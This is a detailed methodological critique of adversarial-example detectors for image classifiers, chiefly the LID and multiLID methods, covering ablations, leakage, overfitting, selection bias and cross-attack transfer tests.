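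With 13 layers and 20 neighbours, unfolding LID in this way gives a detector 260 features instead of 13, so logistic regression fits 261 parameters instead of 14. On a single layer, a regression that gives every multiLID value the same negative weight ranks inputs exactly as LID does, but multiLID also allows unequal weights. Some of the gain from "better features" therefore comes from a more flexible linear classifier.

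### The argument for non-linear separation

Lorenz and colleagues argue that reliable detection requires both unfolded features and a non-linear classifier. They argue for unfolding because LID adds up the rates at which the data fill the space near an input and farther away, which can blur a difference that exists only at close range. When they plotted the multiLID values of 100 benign CIFAR-10 images and 100 images attacked with FGSM, they found several characteristic profiles, some of which would have given very similar LID values.

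The argument for a non-linear classifier starts with the error in the LID estimate. An estimate from n neighbours has a variance of about LID²/n, so with 20 neighbours its standard deviation is about 22% of the LID, or 1.1 for an LID of 5 and 6.7 for an LID of 30. On CIFAR-10, the LID values had a long upper tail and more than one peak, and attacked images tended to have higher values than benign ones. Benign images in the tail are therefore hard to tell from attacked ones, and Lorenz and colleagues expected a linear classifier on LID to be needlessly weak.

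This reasoning is weaker than the case for unfolding. A long tail with several peaks does not by itself justify a non-linear classifier. If inputs with a higher LID are always more likely to be adversarial, ranking by LID is already optimal, whatever the distribution's shape. Noise in the LID estimate also limits every classifier. Larger batches might reduce this noise. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate is unstable on batches of 100 images and found that batches of 1,000 could improve detection.

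The plotted profiles arguably suit a linear classifier. The values for the nearest neighbours were clearly higher for benign images than for attacked ones, and a weighted sum works well with a consistent shift like that.

### The experiment

Lorenz and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Their base networks were wide residual networks on all three datasets and also the older VGG-16 on the two CIFAR datasets, which makes five combinations of dataset and network. They attacked each combination with FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and C&W, giving 30 test conditions.

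The first four attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. DeepFool ran for at most 20 iterations and C&W for 1,000. For each attack, the team drew 2,000 images, made attacked copies and trained on 80% of the data (1,600 benign and 1,600 attacked images). They took neighbours from batches of 100 images, with k = 20, and averaged the results over three random draws of test images.

The study trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on the same attack with the same settings. It lists this as a limitation and states that it does not claim to have solved the actual problem. It adds that anyone deploying the detector would first have to check it against attackers who disguise their changes. The study also tested detectors on attacks they had not been trained on, and some combinations failed.

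### What each change added

An ablation study changes the parts of a system one at a time to measure what each contributes. Lorenz and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network. The "old layers" are the outputs of the network's three main blocks, which another group had used in an earlier comparison. The "new layers" are 13 activation layers spread through the network. These are the AUCs, in per cent:

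| Features | Layers | Classifier | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LID | Old | Logistic regression | 90.29 | 77.79 | 73.79 | 81.20 |
| multiLID | Old | Logistic regression | 100 | 98.68 | 100 | 100 |
| LID | New | Logistic regression | 99.81 | 95.73 | 93.02 | 98.81 |
| multiLID | New | Logistic regression | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| multiLID | New | Random forest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

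The forest did not improve the AUC. The original table also has a second measure, labeled the true-negative rate (the share of benign inputs that pass) in its heading and F1 in the text. On that measure, the forest raised the C&W result from 99.61% to 100% and left the other three at 100%.

The results for all 30 conditions agree. With multiLID on the new layers, logistic regression had an F1 of between 98.0% and 100% in every condition. It fell short of 100% in only nine, all of them with DeepFool or C&W, and the forest brought those nine to 100% as well. Lorenz and colleagues took the LID features for the comparison from the same layers. The largest shortfalls were on the wide residual networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet:

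| F1 | LID, logistic regression | multiLID, logistic regression | multiLID, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-100 | 56.4% | 98.5% | 100% |
| C&W, CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| DeepFool, ImageNet | 56.5% | 98.3% | 100% |
| C&W, ImageNet | 59.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Mean of all 30 conditions | 82.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Averaged over the 30 conditions, unfolding the features added 17.8 points of F1 and the forest added 0.2, which amounts to very few test images. The forest did remove every remaining error, but a linear classifier was already almost perfect, so the results offer little support for the claim that detection requires non-linear separation.

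Another of their tests suggests why the linear classifier did so well. They gave logistic regression more and more of the multiLID features, starting with those the forest had relied on most. On ImageNet, its AUC on DeepFool and C&W was highest only with all of them. Many features apparently each carried a little useful information, which suits a linear classifier because it adds up their weighted contributions.

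The forest may help more than these numbers suggest, because it was added last, when almost no errors remained. Order also affects the gain measured for the new layers. Averaged over the four attacks in the ablation, switching to them raised AUC by 16.1 points with LID but by only 0.3 with multiLID. Unfolding LID into multiLID added 18.9 points on the old layers and 3.2 on the new ones, so whichever of these two changes is made first appears to account for most of the gain.

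A forest on the original LID features might also have gained many points, perhaps enough to close most of the gap. Lorenz and colleagues trained such forests for their tests on unfamiliar attacks, but they give no results for them on the attack used in training. In their results, the forest was almost unnecessary once the features had changed.

### Smaller perturbations

Classifiers are hard to compare when their scores are all near-perfect, so weaker attacks make a more informative test. Lorenz and colleagues varied the strength of APGD-CE, one of the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. According to their main text, the random forest did well at every strength, while the AUC of logistic regression fell as the perturbation shrank. Logistic regression did best at the usual strengths, 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. If so, the random forest helps most against small perturbations,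 which are the hardest to detect.

However, their appendix and the caption both describe the same graph as a comparison of multiLID with LID. In most of their tables, "multiLID" means multiLID with a random forest. The graph may therefore compare LID with logistic regression to multiLID with a random forest, in which case the features changed along with the classifier. According to the main text's description of the graph, three neighbours are enough for high accuracy, but the appendix gives ten.

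The finding is plausible, since the forest's lead also grew as the attack weakened in the 2021 comparison on Fourier features, at least when the features came from the base network's activations. But the multiLID graph is poor evidence for it because the graph has two conflicting descriptions.

### The numbers in the thesis

Lorenz and colleagues published the same tables in the conference version of 2023, and the abstract of their most recent revision, from March 2024, still reports "almost perfect results". Lorenz's thesis has a chapter on multiLID with the same datasets, attacks, sample sizes and number of neighbours, but the perfect scores are gone:

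| Mean F1 over 30 conditions | LID, logistic regression | multiLID, logistic regression | multiLID, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | 82.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Thesis | 76.9% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

The largest drops are for DeepFool and C&W on ImageNet, where the forest's F1 fell from 100% to about 52%. Flagging every input in a balanced test would score higher. The chapter keeps much of the paper's wording, including a sentence about perfect discrimination, but its section on limits calls the results "improved" where the paper called them "almost perfect to perfect". It gives no reason for the change, which leakage in the earlier experiments might explain.

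Unfolding still helps in the thesis, by 6.9 points on average, but replacing logistic regression with the forest does not. The forest had a higher F1 than logistic regression in 14 of the 30 conditions and a lower one in the other 16. Its largest lead was 4.9 points, for C&W on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, and its largest deficit was 3.4 points, for FGSM on CIFAR-10, also with VGG-16. The AUC results are similar, with means of 83.3% for LID, 88.6% for multiLID with logistic regression and 88.4% for multiLID with the forest.

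The average difference between the two classifiers is small compared with the variation between runs. The thesis reports the forest's results in two tables, apparently from separate runs, and individual F1 scores differ by up to 1.2 points between the tables.

The thesis also updates the CIFAR-10 ablation table, but several pairs of values appear in more than one of its rows, which suggests copying errors. The means above come from the larger tables, not this one.

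### A grid of features and classifiers

The general remedy is to test every feature set with every classifier. The original multiLID ablation covers five of the eight possible combinations of two feature sets, two choices of layers and two classifiers. The three missing combinations all use a random forest: LID on the old layers, LID on the new layers and multiLID on the old layers.

A full grid provides enough data to calculate main effects and interactions. The main effect of a classifier is the average change in the score, across all feature sets, when it replaces another classifier. An interaction is how much that change differs between feature sets. If the interaction is close to zero, the classifier adds about the same amount whatever the features, so the main effect is enough to describe its contribution, but the main effect can be badly misleading when the interaction is large.

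Another chapter of Lorenz's thesis contains a good example. He trained both classifiers on the Fourier features that Harder and colleagues had introduced, taken either from the image itself or from the base network's activations. These are the AUCs for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 1/255 per pixel:

| Features | Logistic regression | Random forest | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
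| Spectrum of the image | 61.75% | 75.05% | +13.30 |
| Spectra of the activations | 75.66% | 64.38% | −11.28 |

The forest's main effect is the average of the two changes, about +1 point. This average is small because the changes nearly cancel. The forest raises the AUC by more than 11 points on the image spectrum and lowers it by more than 11 on the activations, so the average alone understates how much the choice of classifier matters. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 24.6 points. A paper that tested only one of the two would report a large gain or a large loss from the forest, depending on which it tested.

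This pattern is also the reverse of the 2021 comparison, where the forest did better on the activations. That comparison used F1, so the different measure may partly explain the reversal, as may differences in layers or tuning.

At 8/255, the forest raised the AUC on the image spectrum from 96.58% to 99.38% and left it almost unchanged on the activations, at 99.90% and 99.85%. The interaction has shrunk to about 3 points only because both classifiers are close to the maximum. Scores this high make it hard to judge how features and classifiers combine, so repeating the comparison with weaker attacks is more useful than adding decimal places.

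The interaction between unfolding and layers in the multiLID ablation is probably a ceiling effect. Unfolding has a main effect of 11.0 points and the new layers have one of 8.2. Together they add 19.2 points to the LID baseline, far less than the 35.0-point sum of their separate gains over it. The baseline AUC was 80.8%, so it could rise by at most 19.2 points.

### Equal tuning

The grid is a fair comparison only if each classifier is set up equally well. Logistic regression needs features on comparable scales and a suitable penalty on large weights, especially with 260 features that overlap heavily. A random forest needs less preparation because its cut-offs depend only on the order of a feature's values. Replacing LID with 1/LID, for instance, makes essentially no difference to a forest but can make a large difference to logistic regression. If a researcher runs both classifiers with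 default settings, some of the forest's lead may come from poor preparation of the logistic regression.

Equal tuning means using the same training, validation and test images for every combination and trying a similar number of settings for each classifier. These settings could include the penalty and feature rescaling for logistic regression, and the tree depth and number of features per split for the forest. The researcher chooses settings using the validation images and uses the test images only for the final score. Otherwise, a classifier with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky result.

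The grid should also include a logistic regression with the features' squares and pairwise products added, since it might match the forest. With LID on 13 layers, that model has 104 features, fewer than multiLID's 260.

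## How can a small attack set make a detector look better than it is?

A detector trained on a small attack set can score highly for three reasons largely unrelated to how well it would work in use. The second-stage classifier may memorise its training examples or learn patterns specific to the one attack that produced them. It may also exploit leakage, a clue in the evaluation data that reveals the label but would be missing in use.

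The usual safeguard, testing on held-out images, exposes memorising because memorised examples don't help with new images. It doesn't expose the other two faults if the held-out images come from the same attack at the same setting and pass through the same code.

| Fault | Does an ordinary held-out split reveal it? | What does reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising | Yes | A gap between training and held-out scores |
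| Specialising | No | Attacks or settings absent from training |
| Leakage | No | Removing the suspected clue and testing again |

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, had the same problem with another kind of detector. Its detectors examine a whole neural network and estimate the probability that someone has planted a trojan in it, which is a hidden fault activated by a trigger in the input. Teams submitted detectors in rounds, each with its own collection of clean and tampered networks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) distinguish over-fitting, which is memorising the training data, from over-specialisation, which is tuning a detector to one round so that it does worse on others.

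They checked for over-fitting by measuring each submission's error on a training set, a test set and a holdout set from the same round. In the fourth round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training networks and poorly on the other two sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the test and holdout networks, and it passed the target for the round.

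To check for over-specialisation, detectors from each of three image-classification rounds were tested on networks from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on networks from the second and fourth. Several of another team's third-round detectors also worked on the second round, but none worked well on the fourth. Testing on more held-out networks from the third round would not have exposed either weakness.

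### More features than examples

Detectors differ enormously in how many features they have for each training example:

| Detector | Features | Attacked training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| multiLID on 13 layers | 260 | 1,600 |
| *SpectralDefense*, groups of layers | 9,216 to 147,456 | About 6,400 |
| 2021 AutoAttack detector, single layers | 32,768 to 327,680 | About 1,200 |

Each training set also has about as many benign images.

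With d features, a flat boundary such as logistic regression's can separate almost any d + 1 examples, whatever their labels. A cut between two points on a line always separates them, and a straight line can separate three points in a plane in any grouping, unless all three lie on one line. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary with w adjustable weights can fit half of all possible labellings of 2w examples. With more examples than that, the share soon falls towards zero if w is large.

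On multiLID, logistic regression has 248 useful weights, since 13 of the 260 features are always zero and the constant adds one. The detector trains on 3,200 examples, well above Cover's halfway point of 496, so logistic regression could not memorise random labels, although it could still overfit somewhat. On the Fourier features of a single layer, it could fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect training score would carry no information. A penalty on large weights limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

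A random forest can memorise its training examples with far fewer features. Its trees usually keep splitting until each final group of training examples has only one label, so the forest classifies nearly all of them correctly even if the labels are random. Its training score is therefore a poor measure of how well it classifies new examples, regardless of the number of features.

The number of features doesn't by itself determine how well a detector does on new images. In two studies, where the attack left its traces mattered more. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues trained logistic regression on one layer at a time. Against APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a layer with 327,680 features reached an F1 of 96%, while the last layer, with 81,920, reached 68%. Harder and colleagues found the opposite pattern on DeepFool, where AUC rose from 62.1% for layers near the input, with 68,608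 features, to 94.8% for the last layers, with 9,216.

Lorenz and colleagues measured multiLID's perfect scores on held-out images, so memorising alone cannot explain them. If the scores are misleading, specialisation or leakage is the more likely reason.

### A thousand images from one attack

A thousand photographs attacked with FGSM at 8/255 show how only one attack behaves. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, and a classifier can learn to treat that pattern as the sign of an attack. Held-out images attacked the same way have the same pattern, so the classifier can score well on them even if it would miss other attacks.

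A simple calculation shows why more images don't help. Let p be a detector's average detection rate over many attacks, and τ the standard deviation of its rate from one attack to another. If a researcher tests m randomly chosen attacks with n images in total, the variance of the measured rate is roughly

τ²/m + p(1 − p)/n

Suppose p is 90% and τ is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 images from one attack, the measured rate typically differs from the average by about 10 points. With 100,000 images from that attack, the typical error is still about 10 points because the extra images shrink only the second term. With 100 images from each of ten attacks, it falls to about 3.3 points. These figures are optimistic because real attackers don't choose their methods at random and may prefer whichever one the detector handles worst.

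Ten named attacks may also amount to fewer than ten independent samples. FGSM, BIM and PGD all change pixels according to the sign of the same gradient. The code released with the LID paper (Ma, 2018), *lid adversarial subspace detection*, includes five attacks, but two are the same BIM procedure with different stopping points. The code also fixes one perturbation size per dataset for FGSM and sets C&W's confidence margin κ to zero. Training on these attacks exposes a detector to very little variation in how an attacker might configure them.

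Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022) criticise most detectors on similar grounds in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*. They argue that training a two-class detector treats the set of possible attacks as closed, which biases the detector towards the attacks in its training data. The set is open because attackers' strategies can vary widely even within the same rules about what they may change.

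### Choosing the winner by its test score

A researcher can overfit the test set without training on it. Suppose a team tries 20 second-stage classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a balanced test set of 400 images and reports the best score. With 400 images, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points, so some classifiers will score above 90% by luck.

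The table gives the average score of the winner if the classifiers' errors are independent:

| Classifiers tried | Winner's score, 400 test images | Winner's score, 4,000 test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 20 | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 93.6% | 91.2% |

With 20 classifiers and 400 images, the winner appears to be 2.7 points better than it is. On fresh images it would average 90.0%. If the team compared it with a single older detector that was equally good, they would report a false gain of about 2.7 points.

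Classifiers that share features and test images tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the winner's average advantage falls to about 1.9 points. But a team that also chooses among several sets of layers, feature scalings and numbers of neighbours can easily try far more than 20 combinations.

Harder and colleagues made several choices of this sort. For example, they picked one of six classifiers on FGSM, and later switched the classifier and layers for DeepFool and C&W on CIFAR-100. They split their data into a training and validation part and a test part, but don't say which images they used to make these choices, so the choices may or may not have inflated their results.

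They also chose a setting for the competing Mahalanobis detector separately for each attack, following another paper's recommendation. The setting controls a small change that the detector makes to every input before measuring it. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.002 for FGSM and 0.00005 for BIM, PGD and DeepFool. Someone running the detector wouldn't know which attack was coming and so couldn't choose the matching value. This tuning helped the baseline, so it would have made their own gain look smaller.

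Testing on examples that nobody used to choose a detector can expose the problem. Reese and colleagues examined whether teams had learned about TrojAI's test set by submitting detectors repeatedly. If they had, their detectors should have done much better on the test networks than on the holdout networks. Reese and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind, but did find some over-fitting to the training networks.

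### Nested cross-validation and learning curves

Setting aside a third group of images is expensive when attacked images are scarce, since C&W can take hours to run. Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small set. With 2,000 photographs and their attacked copies, it could work like this:

1. Divide the photographs into five groups of 400 and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 1,600 into five groups of 320. Train each candidate classifier on four of them and score it on the fifth, rotating until every group has served once.
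3. Retrain the candidate with the best average on all 1,600 photographs, then score it on the 400 set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five original groups and average the five final scores.

Each final score comes from 400 photographs that were not used to choose the classifier. The average of these scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of classifier, which may differ between rounds. With 20 candidates, the procedure trains 505 classifiers, which is practical for logistic regression or a small random forest.

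Ma and colleagues chose k, the number of neighbours for LID, by nested cross-validation within their training images. They tried values from 10 to 100 and took the one with the highest AUC averaged over all five attacks, so k didn't depend on which attack a detector would face. But because all five attacks influenced the choice, none was entirely new to the design in the later cross-attack test.

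A learning curve can show whether a detector has too few training examples. The researcher trains the detector on, say, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 photographs and plots its training and held-out scores at each size. When a classifier is memorising, the training score starts near 100%, the held-out score starts far below it, and the gap narrows as the training set grows. If the held-out score is still rising at 1,600 photographs, more data would probably improve the detector. Plotting a curve for each classifier is also more informative than comparing them at one size, since logistic regression may score higher with 200 photographs and a random forest with 1,600.

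*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) compares detectors trained on two amounts of data. One TrojAI round had 210 training networks across nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each detector, and many of the detectors did poorly. To find out whether the small training set was the cause, the researchers added networks from the test set, which was three times as large, and tested on the separate holdout set. Every detector then had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. The shortage of examples was apparently part of the problem, but that average suggests the round was also hard.

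A learning curve that counts only images can't show whether a detector has specialised in the attacks it was trained on. The detector's held-out score may level off at 99% after 500 FGSM images, and another 5,000 from the same attack would not change it. A more useful curve plots the score on attacks left out of training against the number of attacks and settings included, with the number of training images held fixed.

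### Copies on both sides of the split

If a researcher pools the original, noisy and attacked copies of all the photographs and splits them at random, one copy of a truck photograph may end up in the training set and another in the test set. A classifier that has memorised the truck then has information about the test copy that it would rarely have in deployment, because an attacker's photograph would not normally be in the training set.

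Whether the split raises or lowers the score depends on which copies it separates. If the noisy copy is in training and the original is in the test, recognising the truck leads to the right answer, since both are benign. The same is true if the truck attacked with PGD is in training and the truck attacked with BIM is in the test. But if the original is in training and an attacked copy is in the test, recognising the truck suggests "benign", which is wrong. Random splits are therefore most likely to inflate scores when the attack set contains several similar attacks on each photograph, and may lower them when each photograph has only an original and one attacked copy.

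A grouped split avoids both errors by assigning each photograph and all its copies together to either training or testing. Cross-validation needs the same rule in both its inner and outer rounds. Ma and colleagues divided their photographs before making any copies. Harder and colleagues describe splitting pairs of original and attacked images, which appears to keep each pair together. The multiLID paper doesn't state whether its split keeps copies of a photograph together.

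A classifier can also use clues from how researchers prepare benign images. The multiLID and *SpectralDefense* experiments leave out noisy copies of these images, so a classifier can succeed by recognising any alteration, adversarial or not. Ma's code includes noisy copies and sets the noise level separately for each attack. According to its comments, the results are inaccurate if the noise level doesn't match the size of the attack's perturbation.

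Unrounded pixel values can create a similar clue. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 whole-number levels, but attack algorithms usually produce fractions. Lorenz and colleagues noted in 2021 that saving an attacked image would round its changes to the nearest level. If a test uses unrounded attacked images, a detector that reads pixels directly might recognise them by their fractions. This clue would be missing from any image an attacker had saved in an ordinary file.

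### The reference batch in LID

LID has a subtler problem, because its features depend on other images as well as on the input. Ma and colleagues take a batch of 100 clean photographs, make attacked and noisy copies of them, and then look for each copy's nearest neighbours in that same batch. An attacked image's original is therefore always in its reference batch.

They compute the test features in the same way. But for a new image whose status is unknown, their method uses a batch of clean training images, which would not normally contain the new image's original. The evaluation therefore gives the detector a reference point it would not have in use.

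Having the original image in the batch can change LID drastically. The attacked image in the earlier example has neighbours at distances 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0, and an LID of 7.6. Suppose its original is also in the batch, at distance 0.2, as might happen in an early layer that the attack has barely changed. The four nearest distances become 0.2, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.7, and the LID falls to 1.2.

Ma's code largely removes this effect in early layers, perhaps by accident. It discards each input's smallest distance to the batch. For a clean photograph, this is the zero distance to itself, which must be removed because LID uses logarithms and the logarithm of zero is undefined. When an attacked image is close to its original, the same step discards the distance to that original, which restores the LID of 7.6.

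Discarding the nearest entry in each image's neighbour list can introduce a bias in late layers. An attack that changes the label has often moved the activations towards another class, so the attacked image's nearest neighbour may be a different photograph. The code then discards a genuine neighbour, whereas for a clean photograph it discards only the photograph itself. The benign image with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7. If its next neighbour is at 5, discarding the nearest one leaves distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the LID rises to 2.4 although the image is the same.

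If the data fill the space evenly around the input, discarding a genuine nearest neighbour with k = 20 raises LID by about 16% on average, and the detector treats high LID as a sign of attack. This bias would appear in the late layers, the only ones where LID separated attacked from clean images. But a real effect of the attack would also be strongest there, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the reported AUC comes from the bias.

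It is unconfirmed whether either problem affects multiLID. Lorenz and colleagues thank Ma and colleagues for releasing their code, but don't say how multiLID treats an image's distance to itself or whether the reference batch contains an attacked image's original.

The effect could be large because multiLID keeps each neighbour's value separate. If the zero distances were left in, every clean image and no attacked one would have an infinite first value, or an enormous one after a small numerical correction. Almost any classifier could then score 100%. If multiLID instead discards the smallest distance for every input, as Ma's code does, attacked images that lose a genuine neighbour would have a first value about 27% too low on average, assuming the same k and the same even spread of data. Either error would give clean images higher nearest-neighbour values, as the published profiles show,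 but so would the real difference in geometry that Lorenz and colleagues describe.

Comparing every input, clean or attacked, with the same separate set of clean photographs would remove both problems. A placebo test could measure their effect. The researcher runs unattacked photographs through the code's steps for attacked images, using a batch that doesn't contain them, and trains the detector to tell them from ordinary clean photographs. The AUC should be 0.5, but with Ma's code and k = 20, evenly spread data would give about 0.67 from a single layer.

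## Does the gain hold for attacks absent from training?

In a cross-attack test, the researcher trains the detector on one attack, such as PGD, and tests it on different images perturbed by another, such as DeepFool. This can expose a detector that has specialised in its training attack. Repeating the test for every pair of attacks produces the cross-attack matrix, a square table with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack.

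### Reading a cross-attack matrix

Lorenz and colleagues ran these tests on all five of their combinations of dataset and base network. The table shows the random forest with multiLID features on ImageNet. Each cell gives the AUC and then the accuracy, in per cent:

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 100 / 100 | 70 / 58 | 67 / 59 | 39 / 41 | 51 / 50 | 52 / 51 |
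| BIM | 52 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 83 / 50 | 86 / 50 |
| PGD | 51 / 50 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 74 / 50 | 76 / 50 |
| AutoAttack | 46 / 50 | 96 / 86 | 99 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 49 / 50 | 47 / 50 |
| DeepFool | 56 / 56 | 100 / 52 | 100 / 51 | 28 / 38 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 89 |
| C&W | 57 / 56 | 100 / 53 | 100 / 53 | 33 / 36 | 100 / 86 | 100 / 100 |

The diagonal shows the scores on the training attack, which papers usually put first. Each row shows how well a detector trained on one attack detects the others. The detector trained on BIM, for example, is nearly perfect on PGD and AutoAttack but at chance on FGSM. Each column shows how well detectors trained on other attacks detect a given attack. In the FGSM column, none of these detectors has an AUC above 57%.

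The drop in performance on an unfamiliar attack is best measured against a detector trained on that attack, rather than against the same detector's score on its own training attack, because some attacks are easier to detect than others. Ma and colleagues trained an LID detector on fast-gradient images, and its AUC was 82.38% on that attack and 93.32% on C&W, which it had not seen in training. A detector trained on C&W scored 98.94% on C&W, so the lack of C&W training examples lowered the AUC by 5.6 points.

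A detector may transfer better from one attack to another than in the reverse direction. The forest trained on DeepFool has an AUC of 100% on BIM, while the one trained on BIM has only 83% on DeepFool. This could happen if BIM's larger perturbation leaves all the marks that DeepFool leaves, plus others. A detector trained on BIM may then rely on marks that DeepFool lacks, while one trained on DeepFool can rely only on marks that both attacks leave. This explanation doesn't account for AutoAttack, where the DeepFool-trained forest scored 28%, with large differences between the three random draws of test images.

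The high scores cluster in two groups of related attacks. The first is BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD and runs each attack only on images for which the previous ones failed. The second is DeepFool and C&W, which both look for a small perturbation. The forest's accuracy averages 94% on the eight pairs within these groups and 50% on the other 22. A detector that flagged nothing would also get 50% on these balanced tests.

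### A feature that reverses

The made-up feature from earlier shows how a detector can do worse than chance on a new attack. Suppose again that the feature follows N(0, 1) on benign inputs. The training attack moves it to N(3, 1), but the test attack moves it to N(−3, 1).

Logistic regression learns to treat high values as signs of an attack. Its AUC is 0.98 on the training attack but about 0.02 on the test attack, where almost every attacked input scores below almost every benign one. A decision tree with a single cut, which flags values above 1.5, has an AUC of about 0.47 on the test attack because it gives nearly all inputs of both classes the same low score, and AUC counts each tied pair as half correct.

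The tree's higher AUC is no practical gain. If logistic regression also uses a threshold of 1.5, both detectors flag the same inputs, which are 6.7% of the benign ones and practically none of the attacked ones. The linear score preserves more information, since reversing it would give an AUC of 0.98, but nobody would know to reverse it without examples of the new attack.

Other non-linear classifiers behave differently on the same data. Suppose a radial-kernel machine with γ = 1 stores one adversarial example at 3, with a weight of 1, and one benign example at 0, with a weight of −1. An input at −3 is far from both and scores close to zero, well above the −1 of a typical benign input. The AUC on the test attack is about 0.91. The machine detects the attack because inputs unlike its benign examples score higher than typical benign inputs, so harmless but unusual images would also get high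 scores.

Ma and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. They trained detectors on fast-gradient images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on four other attacks, including JSMA, which repeatedly picks the two most effective pixels and changes only those. Each detector used logistic regression, and the table gives AUCs in per cent:

| Test attack | Kernel density | Dropout uncertainty | LID |
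| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient (training attack) | 64.92 | 70.53 | 82.38 |
| BIM, stopped at boundary | 69.15 | 81.67 | 82.30 |
| BIM, fixed steps | 89.71 | 2.65 | 91.61 |
| JSMA | 85.72 | 86.79 | 89.93 |
| C&W | 91.22 | 91.27 | 93.32 |

The uncertainty detector trained on fast-gradient images learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but fixed-step BIM usually lowers uncertainty, as Feinman and colleagues had found. A detector trained on fixed-step BIM scored 97.32%. That score and the first detector's 2.65% add up to 99.97%, close to the 100% expected if the two detectors differ only in the direction of their ranking.

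With a single feature, logistic regression can only keep or reverse the order of the inputs. Kernel density's AUC on fixed-step BIM should therefore have been close to 98.70%, its score when trained on that attack, or to 1.30%, the score with the order reversed. It was 89.71%, so something besides the training attack must have changed, possibly the way Ma and colleagues rescaled the test features to fit the training data.

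### Logistic regression and random forests on new attacks

The transfer tests of Lorenz and colleagues cover both feature sets and both classifiers, which their tests on familiar attacks do not. With LID features and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on PGD had an average AUC on the other five attacks of 53.7% with logistic regression and 96.5% with a random forest. Averaging all 150 combinations of training attack, test attack, dataset and network gives this grid:

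| Mean AUC on unfamiliar attacks | Logistic regression | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LID | 58.3% | 83.4% |
| multiLID | 76.9% | 84.7% |

On attacks seen in training, the forest adds almost nothing to multiLID. On attacks absent from training, it adds 25 points with LID and 8 with multiLID. When the forest is used, replacing LID with multiLID adds only about 1 point.

The reported gain with LID is probably too large. Of the 150 AUCs for logistic regression on LID, 32 are exactly 50.0% with no variation between draws, which usually means the detector gives almost every input the same score. Yet on CIFAR-10 the same kind of detector, trained on FGSM, had an AUC of 99.5% on that attack, so it must have scored benign and FGSM images differently, and the benign images don't change when the attack does. One possible cause of the 50.0% AUCs is a mistake in scaling the test features, which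 could push every probability to 0 or 1.

The accuracies for logistic regression on multiLID support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, all 60 accuracies are exactly 50.0%, although the AUCs range from 74.6% to 99.8%. These include results for pairs such as PGD and BIM, which are nearly the same attack. A detector that classifies every PGD image correctly should catch at least some BIM images.

Two other sets of results suggest that logistic regression on LID transfers better than these tables imply. Ma and colleagues' fast-gradient detector had AUCs of 82% to 93% on four attacks absent from its training. Harder and colleagues tested LID with logistic regression on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, with batches of 100 images and 20 neighbours, as in the multiLID study. On the eight pairs of attacks that both studies cover, Harder and colleagues' detector had an average AUC of 79%. Lorenz and colleagues'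 logistic regression averaged 71% and their forest 94%, so the forest's lead shrinks from 23 points to 15 when it is compared with Harder and colleagues' detector instead.

Whether the forest helps with multiLID depends on the training attack. When the detectors were trained on BIM, PGD, DeepFool or C&W, the forest had a higher average AUC on new attacks than logistic regression in all 20 comparisons. With FGSM or AutoAttack as the training attack, logistic regression had the higher average in eight of ten comparisons. For example, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and detectors trained on FGSM, logistic regression averaged 80.7% and the forest 73.1%.

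Two rows, DeepFool and C&W on ImageNet, account for nearly half of the forest's 8-point average gain. When trained on DeepFool and tested on PGD on ImageNet, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.2% and the forest had 100.0%. This looks like a larger version of the reversed feature, except that here the forest ranked the new attack correctly instead of falling back to chance.

The forest's perfect transfer scores may have the same cause as its perfect scores on familiar attacks. The forest had an AUC of 100.0% when trained on DeepFool and tested on C&W, and vice versa, for every combination of dataset, network and feature set. In Lorenz's later thesis, however, it could barely detect DeepFool on ImageNet even when trained on that attack. A cross-attack test doesn't remove leakage, because code that treats clean and attacked images differently can create the same clue for every attack, and that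 clue will transfer perfectly.

A cross-attack test can also leak training data into the test set. DeepFool and C&W both make very small changes, so their versions of one photograph are almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a forest that has memorised the photograph will label the test version correctly. The grouped split described earlier therefore has to keep all versions of a photograph, across all attacks, in the same set.

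### When the ranking transfers and the threshold does not

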